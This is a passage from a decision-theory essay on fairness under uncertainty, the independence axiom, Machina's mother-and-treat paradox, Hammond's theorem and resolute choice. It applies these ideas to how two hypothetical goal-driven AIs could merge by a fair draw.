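Most people would probably rank the third prospect first and the first prospect last. The smaller expected utility, an ex ante measure, rises when Bob gets a chance, but it is the same for the two coins, even though only one of them leaves one person worse off than the other. The expected value of the smaller utility is an ex post measure, because it takes the utility of the worse-off person in each result before averaging. It is higher for the coin that Ann and Bob win or lose together, but giving Bob a chance does not by itself raise it. The sum of their utilities does not reflect either difference.

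Averaging the last two columns gives 0, 0.25 and 0.5, which is the ranking most people want. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler, 1997) studies a family of measures that includes averages of this kind. Each measure takes several weighted averages of what people get in the possible cases and counts only the lowest.

Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, applied the same idea to someone with a stake in the result. A man finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and wonders whether to use it secretly or toss a coin for it with his brother. If he gets x and his brother gets y, his satisfaction is

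U(x, y) = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0),

where α measures his envy when he has less and β his guilt when he has more. He then values a lottery at

V = δ·U(expected x, expected y) + (1 − δ)·(expected value of U).

The weight he puts on equal chances rather than equal results is δ, which lies between 0 and 1. Saito proved that if envy is stronger than guilt, he does best to toss the coin when δ is at least (1 + α − β)/(α + β), and to keep the ticket when δ is at most that. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.86. If δ is 0, he cares only about equal results and never tosses the coin, because the brothers end up just as unequal whether or not he tosses it.

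Some people seem to value the chance itself. Saito cites an experiment in which Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni let 60 people choose between taking one euro, giving it to the Red Cross and tossing a coin to decide. A quarter chose the coin. They may have wanted to be fair, but the coin also let them be partly generous while still having a chance of keeping the euro.

### Equal results against unanimous preferences

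Averaging the two kinds of measure ranks three prospects correctly, but Fleurbaey (2009) objects in *Assessing risky social situations* that it also combines the measures' faults.

A climate example shows the fault of the ex ante measure. Suppose the climate will change so that either the far north and south gain while the tropics suffer, or the reverse happens. In both cases the world ends up much more unequal and worse off for it. If everyone's expected utility stays the same, an agent that looks only at expected utilities considers the change harmless, even though it knows it will consider the result a disaster either way.

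An ex post measure avoids this but can go against everyone's preferences, as the agent in the banana example did when it refused a coin toss that both Ann and Bob preferred. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish the ex ante Pareto principle from an ex post one, which applies to people's preferences once the uncertainty is resolved. Concern for equal results conflicts with the ex ante principle. Fleurbaey found that the conflict remains even with a very weak version of that principle, as these three options show.

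| Option | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann gambles alone | 4.1, 2 | 0.1, 2 |
| They gamble together | 2.9, 2.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |

If Ann gambles alone, her expected utility rises from 2 to 2.1 and Bob gets 2 whether she wins or loses, so this seems better than playing safe. Playing safe is better than gambling together, which gives each of them an expected utility of only 1.9 and never makes them unequal. So Ann gambling alone is better than the two of them gambling together.

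An agent that cares enough about equality prefers 2.9 each to 4.1 and 2 after heads, and 0.9 each to 0.1 and 2 after tails. Gambling together is therefore better however the coin lands, which contradicts the previous conclusion. An agent that cares less about equality faces the same contradiction if the gains and losses of 0.1 are made smaller.

Fleurbaey's theorem covers every complete and transitive ranking of such options, for a fixed group of people and fixed probabilities. Suppose that the ranking meets two conditions:

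- An option that gives a better result in every possible case is better.
- If some people all face the same risk, and everyone else faces none and is unaffected, then raising the expected utility of each person at risk is an improvement.

Then there are weights, none negative and at least one positive, such that an option with a higher weighted sum of expected utilities is always better. This is nearly Harsanyi's conclusion, and Fleurbaey reached it without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. So dropping the independence axiom does not by itself allow an agent to care about equal results. It also has to give up one of these two conditions.

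The measures that Fleurbaey favors break the second condition if they give any weight to equality. He concedes that this condition is harder to reject than the full ex ante Pareto principle, because people who all face the same risk win or lose together. His argument against the full principle compares a certain 2 each for Ann and Bob with a coin toss that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. Ann and Bob are each indifferent beforehand, but only because they don't know how the coin will land. If they knew, the winner would want the toss and the loser would want the certain 2. Fleurbaey thinks an agent shouldn't defer to indifference that comes from ignorance, and should instead side with whoever would turn out worse off.

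That is a reasonable position for a government that people can't easily leave. It is much weaker for parties deciding whether to merge, because they have to decide with the information they have. If the merged agent would turn down a gamble that both parties prefer, they have good reason to build a different agent.

### A draw over whose values win

When two parties draw lots over whose values a merged agent will serve, they choose the second prospect in Fleurbaey's example. They can't choose the third, because their goals conflict and they can't both win. The paperclip and staple AIs can have equal results only if both get nothing.

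Equal chances here could mean equal chances of control or equal chances of success. A fair coin gives each AI the same chance of controlling the merged agent, but it gives the paperclip AI a 45% chance of success and the staple AI 40%. To equalise their chances of success, they would have to give paperclips an 8/17 chance of winning the lottery and staples 9/17, which leaves each AI with about a 42% chance of success. The two AIs could reasonably argue for either version.

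Changing the odds cannot make the results more equal. In every outcome at least one of the AIs has a utility of 0, so the expected value of the smaller utility is 0 whether they toss a coin, choose paperclips outright or fight a war that ruins them both. An agent that judged only by this measure would have no reason to prefer the merger to the war. The case for the draw depends entirely on the parties' chances, which are 1 and 0 once the coin has landed. A merged agent that considers only the remaining chances then faces the first of the three prospects and may want to toss again.

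## Why a fair coin seems to call for a second toss

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives the best-known version of this problem. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either of them outright. Before the toss, Benjamin asks her to confirm in writing that she would rather toss a coin than give Abigail the treat, and she does. The coin lands heads, so Abigail wins. Before the mother hands over the treat, Benjamin produces the note. Without another toss, Abigail is certain to get the treat, and the mother has written that she would rather toss a coin than give it to her.

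Benjamin's argument works equally well after the second toss. If Abigail wins again, he still has the note. If he wins, Abigail can ask for a note of her own, because her mother would also rather toss a coin than give Benjamin the treat. Every toss ends with a known winner, and a mother who thinks only about what can still happen will always prefer another toss to giving that winner the treat, so she never hands it over.

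Under the quadratic rule from Epstein and Segal's work, a certain winner scores 0.5, a fair coin scores 0.75, and giving neither child anything scores 0. Suppose each extra toss takes 0.01 off the score. After each toss, she can hand over the treat for a score of 0.5 or toss again for 0.74, so she always tosses again and neither child gets the treat. Earlier deductions don't affect her choice, because she can't recover them. After 25 extra tosses, the deductions equal the whole advantage of a fair coin over simply picking a child. After 75, they equal the fair coin's entire score.

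### The mother's choice as a decision tree

A decision tree is a diagram of a problem that unfolds in stages. At a chance node, an event settles which branch comes next, and at a choice node, the agent picks one. The mother's tree opens with a chance node, the first toss. If the coin lands tails, Benjamin gets the treat and the tree ends. If it lands heads, she comes to a choice node with two branches: she can give the treat to Abigail, or toss a second time and abide by the result. (In the full story she could also reconsider after tails, but one choice is enough for the argument.)

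If she plans to keep to the first result, each child has a 50% chance. If she plans to toss again after heads, Abigail has to win twice, so her chance falls to 25% and Benjamin's rises to 75%. The quadratic rule gives these scores:

| When the mother compares | Keep to the first result | Toss again after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| After it lands heads | 0.50 | 0.75 |

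At first she intends to abide by the result, but she changes her mind when the coin lands heads, even though she knew all along that it might.

Her preferences violate the independence axiom. Let A be a fresh toss, B the treat going to Abigail and C the treat going to Benjamin. She prefers A to B, yet she prefers ½B + ½C to ½A + ½C. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out why any such pair of preferences leads to the same trouble:

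1. Before the chance node, the agent compares the two plans by the lotteries they produce, and prefers the plan that ends in B. This step assumes that a plan is worth exactly as much as the lottery it produces, which decision theorists call reduction.
2. The agent reaches the choice node, so C is no longer possible. If its choice is forward-looking, meaning that it depends only on what can still happen, it ignores C and compares A with B on their own.
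3. It prefers A, so it departs from its plan.

Ruling out a second toss would not solve the problem. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, consider someone who likes one outcome slightly better than the other, but likes the coin toss better than both. If the mother slightly prefers giving the treat to Abigail, she would still prefer that after the coin lands tails and Benjamin wins. Without a second toss, she would give it to Abigail whichever way the coin lands.

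Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe a similar case with three people, R, B and G. A decision-maker can give a good to R, or toss a coin between B and G, who would each get slightly less out of the good than R would. The toss gives two people a chance instead of one, so a decision-maker who cares about equal chances may prefer it. Once the coin has landed, though, there are no chances left to equalise, and R would still benefit slightly more than the winner. The decision-maker therefore gives the good to R whether the coin lands heads or tails.

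A broken plan can even destroy the prize. *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) analyses a game in which a random device proposes how to divide a pie between two players. One player, the responder, can accept the proposal or reject it, and if she rejects it, neither player gets anything. Suppose each player has an even chance of being offered the whole pie. A responder who cares about expected shares plans to accept either result, since both players expect half a pie. If the device then offers the pie to the other player and she looks only at the actual division, she may prefer to reject it, since she gets nothing either way. Trautmann and Wakker conclude that anyone who values fair procedures has to give up either forward-looking choice or dynamic consistency (carrying out the original plan at each later choice).

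#### The same trouble without any fairness

Machina's Benjamin learned his trick from a textbook by the decision analyst Howard Raiffa. Raiffa's own example, from 1968, involves one person and money. As Lotito recounts it, the person will draw a ball at 9:00 from an urn that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a prize known in advance. A white ball gives them a choice, at 9:05, between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 they have to announce which they would take if they draw white.

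Many people would announce different choices depending on the orange prize. If it is $1 million, they would plan to take the certain million after a white ball, because then they get a million whichever ball they draw. If it is nothing, they would plan to gamble, because they will probably leave with nothing anyway. But once they have drawn a white ball, the orange prize no longer affects what they can win. A forward-looking person, who considers only what can still happen, makes the same choice in both versions and so breaks one of the two announcements.

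An agent that dislikes coin tosses can also get into difficulty. Doody's *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* describes a risk-averse gambler who values each of two bets on a horse race at $2.125, but a coin toss between them at only about $2.03. Suppose she can choose either bet or $2.125 in cash. She likes all three equally, so if she expects to pick at random, the offer is worth just $2 to her. She would then rather have a certain $2.06 than the offer, although she prefers each of the three prizes to $2.06.

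### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that, under certain premises, only an agent that obeys the independence axiom can avoid such trouble in every decision tree. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the result for trees in which the agent knows the probability of every chance event and none of them is zero. It concerns rules that mark at least one option as acceptable at each choice node, and has three premises:

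- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every possible finite decision tree whose end points carry consequences from a given set.
- **Consistency in subtrees.** At any choice node, the rule accepts the same options as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- **Consequentialism.** If two trees put the same lotteries over consequences within reach, acceptable behavior leads to the same ones in both, whatever the shapes of the trees.

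A rule that meets all three premises always picks the best available lottery according to some complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. If small changes in the probabilities also never make an acceptable option abruptly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility. The converses also hold, so every expected-utility maximiser meets the premises, as Grilo (2026) notes in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a post with an AI-written summary that Hammond called very good.

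The derivation of independence needs only three trees.

1. The first tree offers a single choice between A and B. Suppose the agent accepts only A.
2. The second tree puts a chance node in front of that choice. With probability p the agent reaches the choice, and otherwise it gets C. By consistency in subtrees, it still accepts only A when it gets there, so its behavior in the whole tree produces pA + (1 − p)C.
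3. The third tree offers a choice between pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C at the start, with nothing to decide later. The second tree put the same two lotteries within reach, so by consequentialism the agent must again accept only pA + (1 − p)C. This is what the independence axiom requires.

In the second tree, a forward-looking mother fails at the last step. She tosses again after heads, which leaves the children with odds of 25% and 75%, although she would choose 50% for each child if she could settle the odds at the start.

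Most later writers use "consequentialism" for forward-looking choice, which is close to Hammond's consistency in subtrees. Hammond uses the word for a condition similar to reduction but stronger. *Consequentialist constructions* (2012), a chapter by the philosopher Edward McClennen, finds that Hammond's way of applying this one principle closely matches a framework with four separate conditions. *On The Independence Axiom* gives a shorter version, that dynamic consistency and forward-looking choice together imply independence, but leaves reduction unstated. With reduction included, an agent that violates independence can't meet all three conditions in every tree.

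The theorem does not establish which of them to give up. The mother could stop preferring the coin, resolve to treat the first toss as final, or count losing a fair toss as a different outcome from never having had a chance. Hammond defends the premises by arguing that people can usually change their minds in real decisions, so anyone who departs from expected utility risks making plans that they later revise even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Forward-looking choice is also appealing because it stops people from spending more money just to justify what they have already spent. But it also keeps the mother paying, because she disregards the earlier tosses as well as the earlier fees.

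Dekel and colleagues list several very different results that theorists have reached from other assumptions. On Machina's approach, dynamic consistency places no restriction on preferences. Green's requires that an agent never prefer a lottery to both of its outcomes, and Gul and Lantto's requires that every lottery rank between its outcomes. Hammond's approach and Karni and Safra's allow only expected utility. Green's condition and Gul and Lantto's allow some violations of independence, but not the mother's, because she prefers the coin toss to a certain win for either child. So a merged agent that values fair chances can't escape the problem just by weakening independence a little. It needs something like Machina's approach, in which risks that an agent has already run still count.

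### Charging for each change of mind

Someone who knows the mother's preferences can make money from them, using a two-payment scheme described in *On The Independence Axiom*. Suppose she plans to toss again after heads, which scores 0.69. For a fee of 0.05, the exploiter lets her switch to keeping the first result, and she agrees because that scores 0.75. If the coin lands heads, he lets her toss again for another 0.20, and she agrees because a toss scores 0.75 and a certain win for Abigail only 0.5. She has then paid 0.25 to follow her original plan. If the coin lands tails, the exploiter still profits from the first fee.

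*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) defines a money pump more narrowly, as a case in which an agent pays a fee and ends up back in an earlier decision position. The mother's repeated tosses fit this definition because whenever she pays for another toss and Abigail wins again, she faces the same choice with less money.

A mother who can predict her own choices won't lose money this way. She sees that each toss would only lead to another, so she gives the treat to one of the children at once and saves the fees. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same in their three-person case, where a decision-maker who has foresight but still chooses only by what lies ahead gives the good to R without tossing. Foresight protects the decision-maker from exploitation, but it removes the fair chance that made the coin attractive.

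Philosophers disagree about how much the lost fees prove. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that an agent's behavior over time cannot show that it is irrational if it values certain prospects in their own right, and not only for the outcomes they may lead to. On this view, each fee buys the mother another fair toss, which she values in itself. She may therefore not be irrational, but the extra tosses are of little use to the children, who wanted the treat.

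### A merged agent that never starts work

The paperclip and staple AIs are in the same position as the children if they build an agent that scores each option by multiplying their chances of success. If the coin lands on paperclips, making paperclips still scores 0, while another toss scores 0.18, as the first did. The agent tossed the coin to avoid giving one party everything, and a forward-looking agent has the same reason not to carry out the result.

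The mother would stop if the burden of another toss exceeded 0.25, but this agent would accept any loss that left both AIs some chance, because any product above zero beats zero. Suppose each extra toss uses up enough time and energy to reduce both AIs' chances by 1% of what they were. After 41 extra tosses, a final coin toss would give the paperclip AI just under a 30% chance and the staple AI about 26%. Both would have done better in the war they merged to avoid, where each had a 30% chance, but the agent would still rather toss again than start work.

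A weighted-sum agent whose weights make the two plans tie doesn't have this problem, because it won't toss again if it has to give up anything to do so. For the same reason, it wouldn't have given up anything for the first toss. If the parties want an agent that values a fair draw enough to give up something for one, and the agent considers only what can still happen, it will also give up something to repeat the draw.

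Giving the agent foresight brings back the AIs' original disagreement. Suppose the agent slightly prefers the plan that is more likely to succeed, and foresees that it would never make staples even if staples won the draw. It then skips the draw and makes paperclips. The staple AI can predict this before the merger, just as it could with the weighted-sum agent, so it refuses to merge.

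## Three ways to stand by the first toss

The mother who keeps tossing a coin for the treat and the merged agent that keeps redrawing both do whatever looks best at the moment. Decision theorists call this myopic choice. Lotito compares it with two alternatives, using an example from Hammond (1976). Someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. They would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. Their second choice is never to take it, and their last is to become an addict. But once they have started, addiction will make them want to continue. A myopic person starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated person foresees this and never starts. A resolute person starts, then stops as planned despite the craving.

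Either alternative would keep the mother from tossing forever. A third reply would too, and it keeps her way of choosing but describes the outcomes differently. On this view, a treat that Abigail wins in a fair draw is a different outcome from one her mother simply gives her.

### Keeping the plan

McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent compares complete plans at the start, picks the best one, and follows it even if it would later prefer something else. The mother's best plan at the start is to keep the first result. If she is resolute, she gives Abigail the treat after heads, even though a fresh comparison at that point would favor another toss.

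Machina arrived at the same behavior without asking the mother to act against her preferences. On Machina's view, a risk that someone has run still counts after it has come to nothing. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* quotes Machina's description of such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed". Dekel and colleagues explain that the agent derives its later preferences from its earlier ones, taking into account any risk it has already borne. After heads, the mother still counts the 50% chance that Benjamin had. If she gives Abigail the treat, each child will have had a 50% chance, which scores 0.75 under the quadratic rule. If she tosses again, Abigail will have had a 25% chance and Benjamin 75%, which scores 0.69. She compared the same two scores before the toss, so she has no reason to change her mind.

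The same method gets the merged agent to start work. Suppose it multiplies the two AIs' chances of success, and paperclips win the draw. Making paperclips now scores 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, because the staple AI had a 40% chance before the coin landed. Another toss would give the paperclip AI an overall chance of 22.5% and the staple AI 60%, which scores only 0.135, so the agent makes paperclips. But if the agent discovers that the coin had heads on both sides, the staple AI never had a chance. Making paperclips then scores 0 and a fair toss scores 0.18, so the agent tosses a fair coin.

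Trautmann and Wakker apply the idea to their pie game, in which a responder can reject a division that gives her nothing. If she takes into account the risks she has run, she accepts the offer because she had an equal chance of being offered the whole pie. They conclude that resolute choice can justify keeping to a fair procedure even when no outside device binds anyone to it.

### A couple who may move to California

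Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* treats a married couple as a single agent. Alice and Bob are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is so much stronger that they would move to Boston if these were the only options.

Then Bob hears about a unique job in California. He would like living there far more than in either of the other cities, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They think there is an 80% chance that he will get an offer next week. If he does, they will go. If he doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob already does so well in the 80% of cases that end in California.

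This plan violates the independence axiom. The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, yet they prefer "California with an 80% chance, otherwise Atlanta" to "California with an 80% chance, otherwise Boston".

Garrabrant calls preferences like these geometrically rational. An agent of this kind takes each party's expected utility from a lottery and then forms a weighted geometric mean of the results. For two parties with weights w and 1 − w, the score of a lottery L is

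G(L) = EU₁(L)^w × EU₂(L)^(1 − w),

where all the utilities lie between fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. Garrabrant's full definition allows any number of utility functions and uses a probability distribution over them as the weights. If all the weight falls on one function, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. With two equal weights, the score is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities, so it ranks options in the same order as the multiplying rule from the paperclip example.

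Garrabrant doesn't give utilities for the couple, but these numbers fit the story:

| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.120 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| California | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.400 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.370 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 |

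If the couple learn they can't go to California, someone who knows they prefer Boston to Atlanta might offer to let them switch to Boston for a penny. A couple who looked only at the two remaining cities would compare 0.16 for Boston with 0.12 for Atlanta and pay. Alice and Bob refuse. They are happy to move to Atlanta because the plan that sends them there also gave Bob a chance of California. Garrabrant calls this being updateless, which means that the couple still take into account the cases in which they went to California after learning they can't go. In a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant says that every argument he knows for utility functions assumes the opposite, that an agent stops caring about other possible worlds once it learns it isn't in them.

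In Garrabrant's extension of the example, Bob gets the offer, the couple decide on California without discussing any alternative, and the job loses its funding overnight. They have never compared Atlanta with Boston, but they might still reason that they would have chosen Atlanta as their fallback if they had thought about it in advance, and so go there now.

### Why obey an earlier plan?

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects six accounts from the literature of how a resolute agent sticks to its plan. In the simplest, the agent follows the plan while preferring not to. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational if the agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about. When the mother adopted the plan, it served her ends better than having no plan. Once the coin has landed, the alternative is another toss, which she prefers.

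She might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan. That would work, but Gustafsson takes it as an admission that something was wrong with the preferences she had to abandon. Or adopting the plan might make her unable to toss again. Gustafsson replies that people can usually still depart from a plan they have made. If the mother can remove the option to toss again, doing so is an extra choice at the start, and someone could charge her for it.

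The other three accounts add little. A wish to be steadfast should be counted among the mother's preferences from the start. A preference for sticking to her plan needs a reason, and Gustafsson denies that having made the plan is one. A rule of following the plan unless she prefers otherwise doesn't help, because she does prefer otherwise.

Some of these objections matter less to parties designing a merged agent than to a person examining her own preferences. If changing the agent's preferences before the draw makes it carry out the result, the paperclip and staple AIs can make the change without minding that it counts against their first design.

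Machina's version also avoids the first two objections. The mother doesn't act against her preferences or replace them, since she ranks whole lotteries the same way before and after the toss. *On The Independence Axiom* makes this reply to Gustafsson on behalf of agents who judge an entire course of events. A commenter on the essay objected that an agent that ignores what is still possible will pass up gains by its own standards. But that assumes the agent's standards concern only what is still possible, which Machina denies. The harder objection is Gustafsson's comparison with sunk costs. If Benjamin's half chance is gone, like money already spent, it is hard to see why it should affect who gets the treat now.

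Johanna Thoma argues in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* that no single standard settles this dispute in favor of the independence axiom. If we judge an agent by her preferences over the lotteries still open to her, the mother is right to toss again and does nothing wrong by abandoning her old plan. If we judge her by her preferences over the lotteries open at the start, she is right to stop. Hammond's theorem counts against her only if she has to meet both standards at once, and Thoma sees no reason why she should.

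Under a third standard, only outcomes matter, and lotteries are a means to them. Thoma illustrates it with a Cookie Monster that wants nothing but cookies and must choose between 40 cookies and a 50% chance of 100. Neither choice seems to be a mistake, because wanting cookies doesn't determine how much risk to take. If rationality is this permissive about lotteries, an agent can go against its own preference between two of them without being irrational, so resolute choice is allowed but not required.

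#### Which earlier moment counts

Even if an earlier standpoint can bind an agent, we still have to determine which one does. McClennen usually defends a plan by arguing that it saves resources the agent values both when making the plan and when carrying it out. The philosopher Adrian Piper argues in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that resolute choice doesn't depend on such savings. Piper concludes that what people would have resolved to do can matter even if they never considered the question, and McClennen accepts this. Garrabrant's couple rely on what they would have resolved when the job disappears overnight.

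But Alice and Bob could have considered the question at many different times. Suppose that before Bob heard of the job, Alice was just as likely as he was to be the one with an 80% chance of a wonderful job somewhere, worth 1 to her and 0.4 to Bob. If they plan to fall back on Boston whenever a job falls through, each has an expected utility of 0.64, and the product is 0.4096. Planning to choose Atlanta if Bob's job falls through would raise Alice's expected utility to 0.66 and lower Bob's to 0.62, for a product of 0.4092. Judged from that earlier time, they should go to Boston, because Alice's chance of good luck already balances Bob's.

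Much of this difficulty goes away when the parties actually made an agreement, because the agreement has a date. The paperclip and staple AIs can specify that the merged agent must count every risk from the merger onward and none from before it. A merged agent bound by agreements its parties never made would have to pick the starting point itself, and that choice could decide who wins.

Resolute choice is also harder to compute. An agent that looks only ahead can solve a decision tree by dynamic programming, settling the last choices first and then treating them as fixed. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* interprets resolute choice as cooperation between the agent's successive selves, and points out that dynamic programming no longer works once the best choice at one node depends on the rest of the tree. The agent has to compare complete plans instead, and 20 two-way choices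 can produce more than a million of them. The extra work is trivial for one coin toss, but a merged agent that makes decisions for centuries couldn't list all its plans.

### Planning around the change of mind

A sophisticated agent takes its future preferences as given. It starts with the last choice it might face, works out what it will prefer there, then moves back one step at a time, rejecting any plan it knows it won't carry out. Bradley and Stefánsson report that most decision theorists think rationality requires this. Planning this way protects the mother from paying for each change of mind. But if she can always toss again, it also makes her give the treat to one child outright, for a score of 0.5.

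An agent who looks ahead can stand by a fair lottery only in favorable conditions. If she has just one toss and doesn't mind who wins, she can toss the coin and will have no reason to ignore the result. This no longer holds if she prefers one winner even slightly.

Bradley and Stefánsson consider a choice between giving a good to R and tossing a coin to decide whether B or G gets it, where the toss slightly reduces the good's value to the winner. They suggest that a half chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. If, for illustration, a chance p is worth √p times the good and the toss reduces the good's value by 2%, the two half chances are worth 2 × 0.71 × 0.98, or about 1.39 in total, compared with 1 for giving the good to R. But once the coin has landed, giving the good to the winner would be worth 0.98, and giving it to R would still be worth 1. A decision-maker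 who foresees this never tosses, so B and G lose their chances over a difference of 2%.

Sophisticated choice isn't a complete defence against exploitation either. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a scheme that works on agents with foresight, and it can be applied to the mother. Suppose she can toss again only once, and only after heads. Before the first toss, someone offers to take the coin away as soon as it has landed, for a fee that lowers her score by 0.03. She foresees that if she refuses, she will toss again after heads, so refusing is worth 0.69. Accepting is worth 0.75 − 0.03 = 0.72, so she pays. She could have had 0.75 by refusing the offer and not tossing again.

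*On The Independence Axiom* at first claimed that sophisticated agents could not be exploited, but added a correction after Elliott Thornley objected in the comments. Gustafsson and Thoma draw different lessons from such exploitation schemes. Gustafsson blames the agent's preferences, because they stop it from getting the better result for free. Thoma thinks that, if only outcomes matter, the agent could just as well keep its preferences and give up sophisticated choice.

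The fee may be worth paying in practice. A mother who would otherwise have to pick a child outright gains up to 0.25 by paying someone to enforce the first toss. The parties to a merger could also enforce the first toss by putting the draw and its execution out of the merged agent's control, as they do when they toss the coin before building the agent.

### A treat won and a treat given

The last reply counts how a child gets the treat as part of the outcome. Suppose a treat won in a fair draw is worth 0.75 to the mother, whichever child wins it, and a treat she hands to either child as a favor is worth 0.5. Tossing the coin then has an expected utility of ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.75, so she prefers it to picking a child. The lottery is now exactly as good as its outcomes, as the independence axiom requires.

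After heads, the mother can give Abigail a treat that Abigail has won, which is worth 0.75 for certain. If a second toss also counts as a fair draw, tossing again is worth 0.75 too, and the slightest drawback is enough to stop her. The second toss is worth less if she thinks Benjamin would be getting something that belonged to Abigail. Benjamin's note also no longer supports tossing again, because his mother was writing about giving Abigail the treat as a favor.

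Her earlier violation of independence disappears for the same reason. It depended on counting "giving Abigail the treat" as the same outcome whether or not Abigail had won a toss.

Unlike the AI whose utility function simply depends on how the coin lands, a merged agent with utilities of this kind has no motive to rig the draw, because it values a rigged win less than a fair one. The parties would still have to define a fair draw precisely enough that the agent couldn't pass off a coin it controls as fair.

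#### Whether this rescues too much

The standard objection is that the same move can excuse anything. Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a candidate for a university job in 1955 whose preferences among three contracts form a circle. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean offers him a series of exchanges at $20 each, and after three he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer. He could claim that he has been consistent, because a full professorship reached through two other contracts is a different outcome from the one he started with.

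*On The Independence Axiom* concludes that the axiom can be true by definition or useful, but not both. If outcomes may include anything about how they came about, no behavior could violate independence, and the axiom gives no guidance. If outcomes are things like money and years of life, the axiom does give guidance, and many people violate it.

Gustafsson responds by restricting how we may describe outcomes. We should treat two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may prefer one to the other. The candidate's excuse fails this test, because Gustafsson considers it irrational to care, for its own sake, about having paid for something that was once free. A fair draw seems to do much better, because Abigail and Benjamin can both give a reason for caring whether their mother tossed a coin or picked her favorite, and that reason doesn't depend on any plan of hers. But we can apply the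 test only if we already have a view about which preferences are rational, so we can't use it as a neutral way to find out which ones are.

Evidence can help show whether a redescription is honest. Thornley defends some apparent violations of independence by saying that winning nothing after narrowly missing a fortune brings extra disappointment. One commenter proposed testing this by offering people similar gambles on behalf of a charity, without ever telling them the results. If they choose as before, disappointment can't be the explanation. Similarly, we could ask whether the mother would still toss the coin if the children could never find out.

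Fair draws also raise a more technical difficulty. The independence axiom applies to mixtures at every probability, but "Abigail wins a fair draw against Benjamin" can't be an outcome of a lottery that gives Abigail a 90% chance, and it can't be certain from the start. Gustafsson notes that outcomes containing information about the rest of a decision tree can occur only in some trees. Hammond's theorem assumes that the agent can face every tree, so it no longer applies. The mother satisfies independence partly because the axiom now covers fewer comparisons.

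Garrabrant's couple show how detailed the descriptions of outcomes may have to become. With the utilities in the table, Atlanta is a better fallback than Boston only if the chance of the job was above 25%, so the outcome has to include the application's odds of success as well as the fact that it failed. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* warns that if outcomes include the whole lottery behind them, they multiply until the theory puts almost no constraint on choices. A merger that involves only one draw needs far less detail, because distinguishing a fair draw from a favor is enough.

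### What the coin has already given

Bradley and Stefánsson defend the plan to toss by explaining why a chance that has come to nothing might still matter. They think the argument from foresight is too pessimistic, because people often toss coins to be fair to one another and usually abide by the result.

On Bradley and Stefánsson's account, the plan to toss benefits B and G before the coin lands, because it gives each of them a chance. If chances are valuable in themselves, part of this benefit remains whichever way the coin falls. Giving the good to R would then destroy what remains, so the best choice at that point is to honor the result, even though R would get slightly more out of the good. The decision-maker can foresee this, and so can toss the coin knowing that the result will stand. Bradley and Stefánsson regard this as an example of what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise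 choice, which combines foresight with resolve.

A later act can destroy an earlier benefit here because B and G had real chances only if the decision-maker was going to respect the coin. If the good was always going to end up with R, neither had any chance. The argument is weaker against a rare lapse. If a decision-maker respects the coin 99% of the time, B and G each had at least a 49.5% chance, and one broken promise today doesn't change that.

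They answer Benjamin's demand for another toss in the same way. A second toss looks fair by itself, but it makes the overall chances unequal. Suppose the coin lands heads and B wins. If the decision-maker then tosses again, B has to win twice, so B's overall chance is ½ × ½ = ¼ and G's is ¾.

This calculation assumes that the decision-maker would have accepted tails. A decision-maker who would have tossed again after either result gives B and G equal chances, and the only objection to that policy is that the extra toss takes effort without making anything fairer. Bradley and Stefánsson mention another explanation, from the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen, which they consider compatible with their own. In his account, once the coin lands heads, B owns the good and G no longer has a claim to it. That rules out both kinds of second toss, whatever one thinks about the value of chances.

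Their defence can take two forms, depending on how we describe the outcomes. If we describe them only by who gets the good, the decision-maker lets a past benefit affect a present choice, and so gives up forward-looking choice. If the description also includes the chances people had, the decision-maker is still looking ahead, to an outcome in which B and G were treated fairly. Keeping the plan and redescribing the outcomes then lead to the same behavior, for the same reason.

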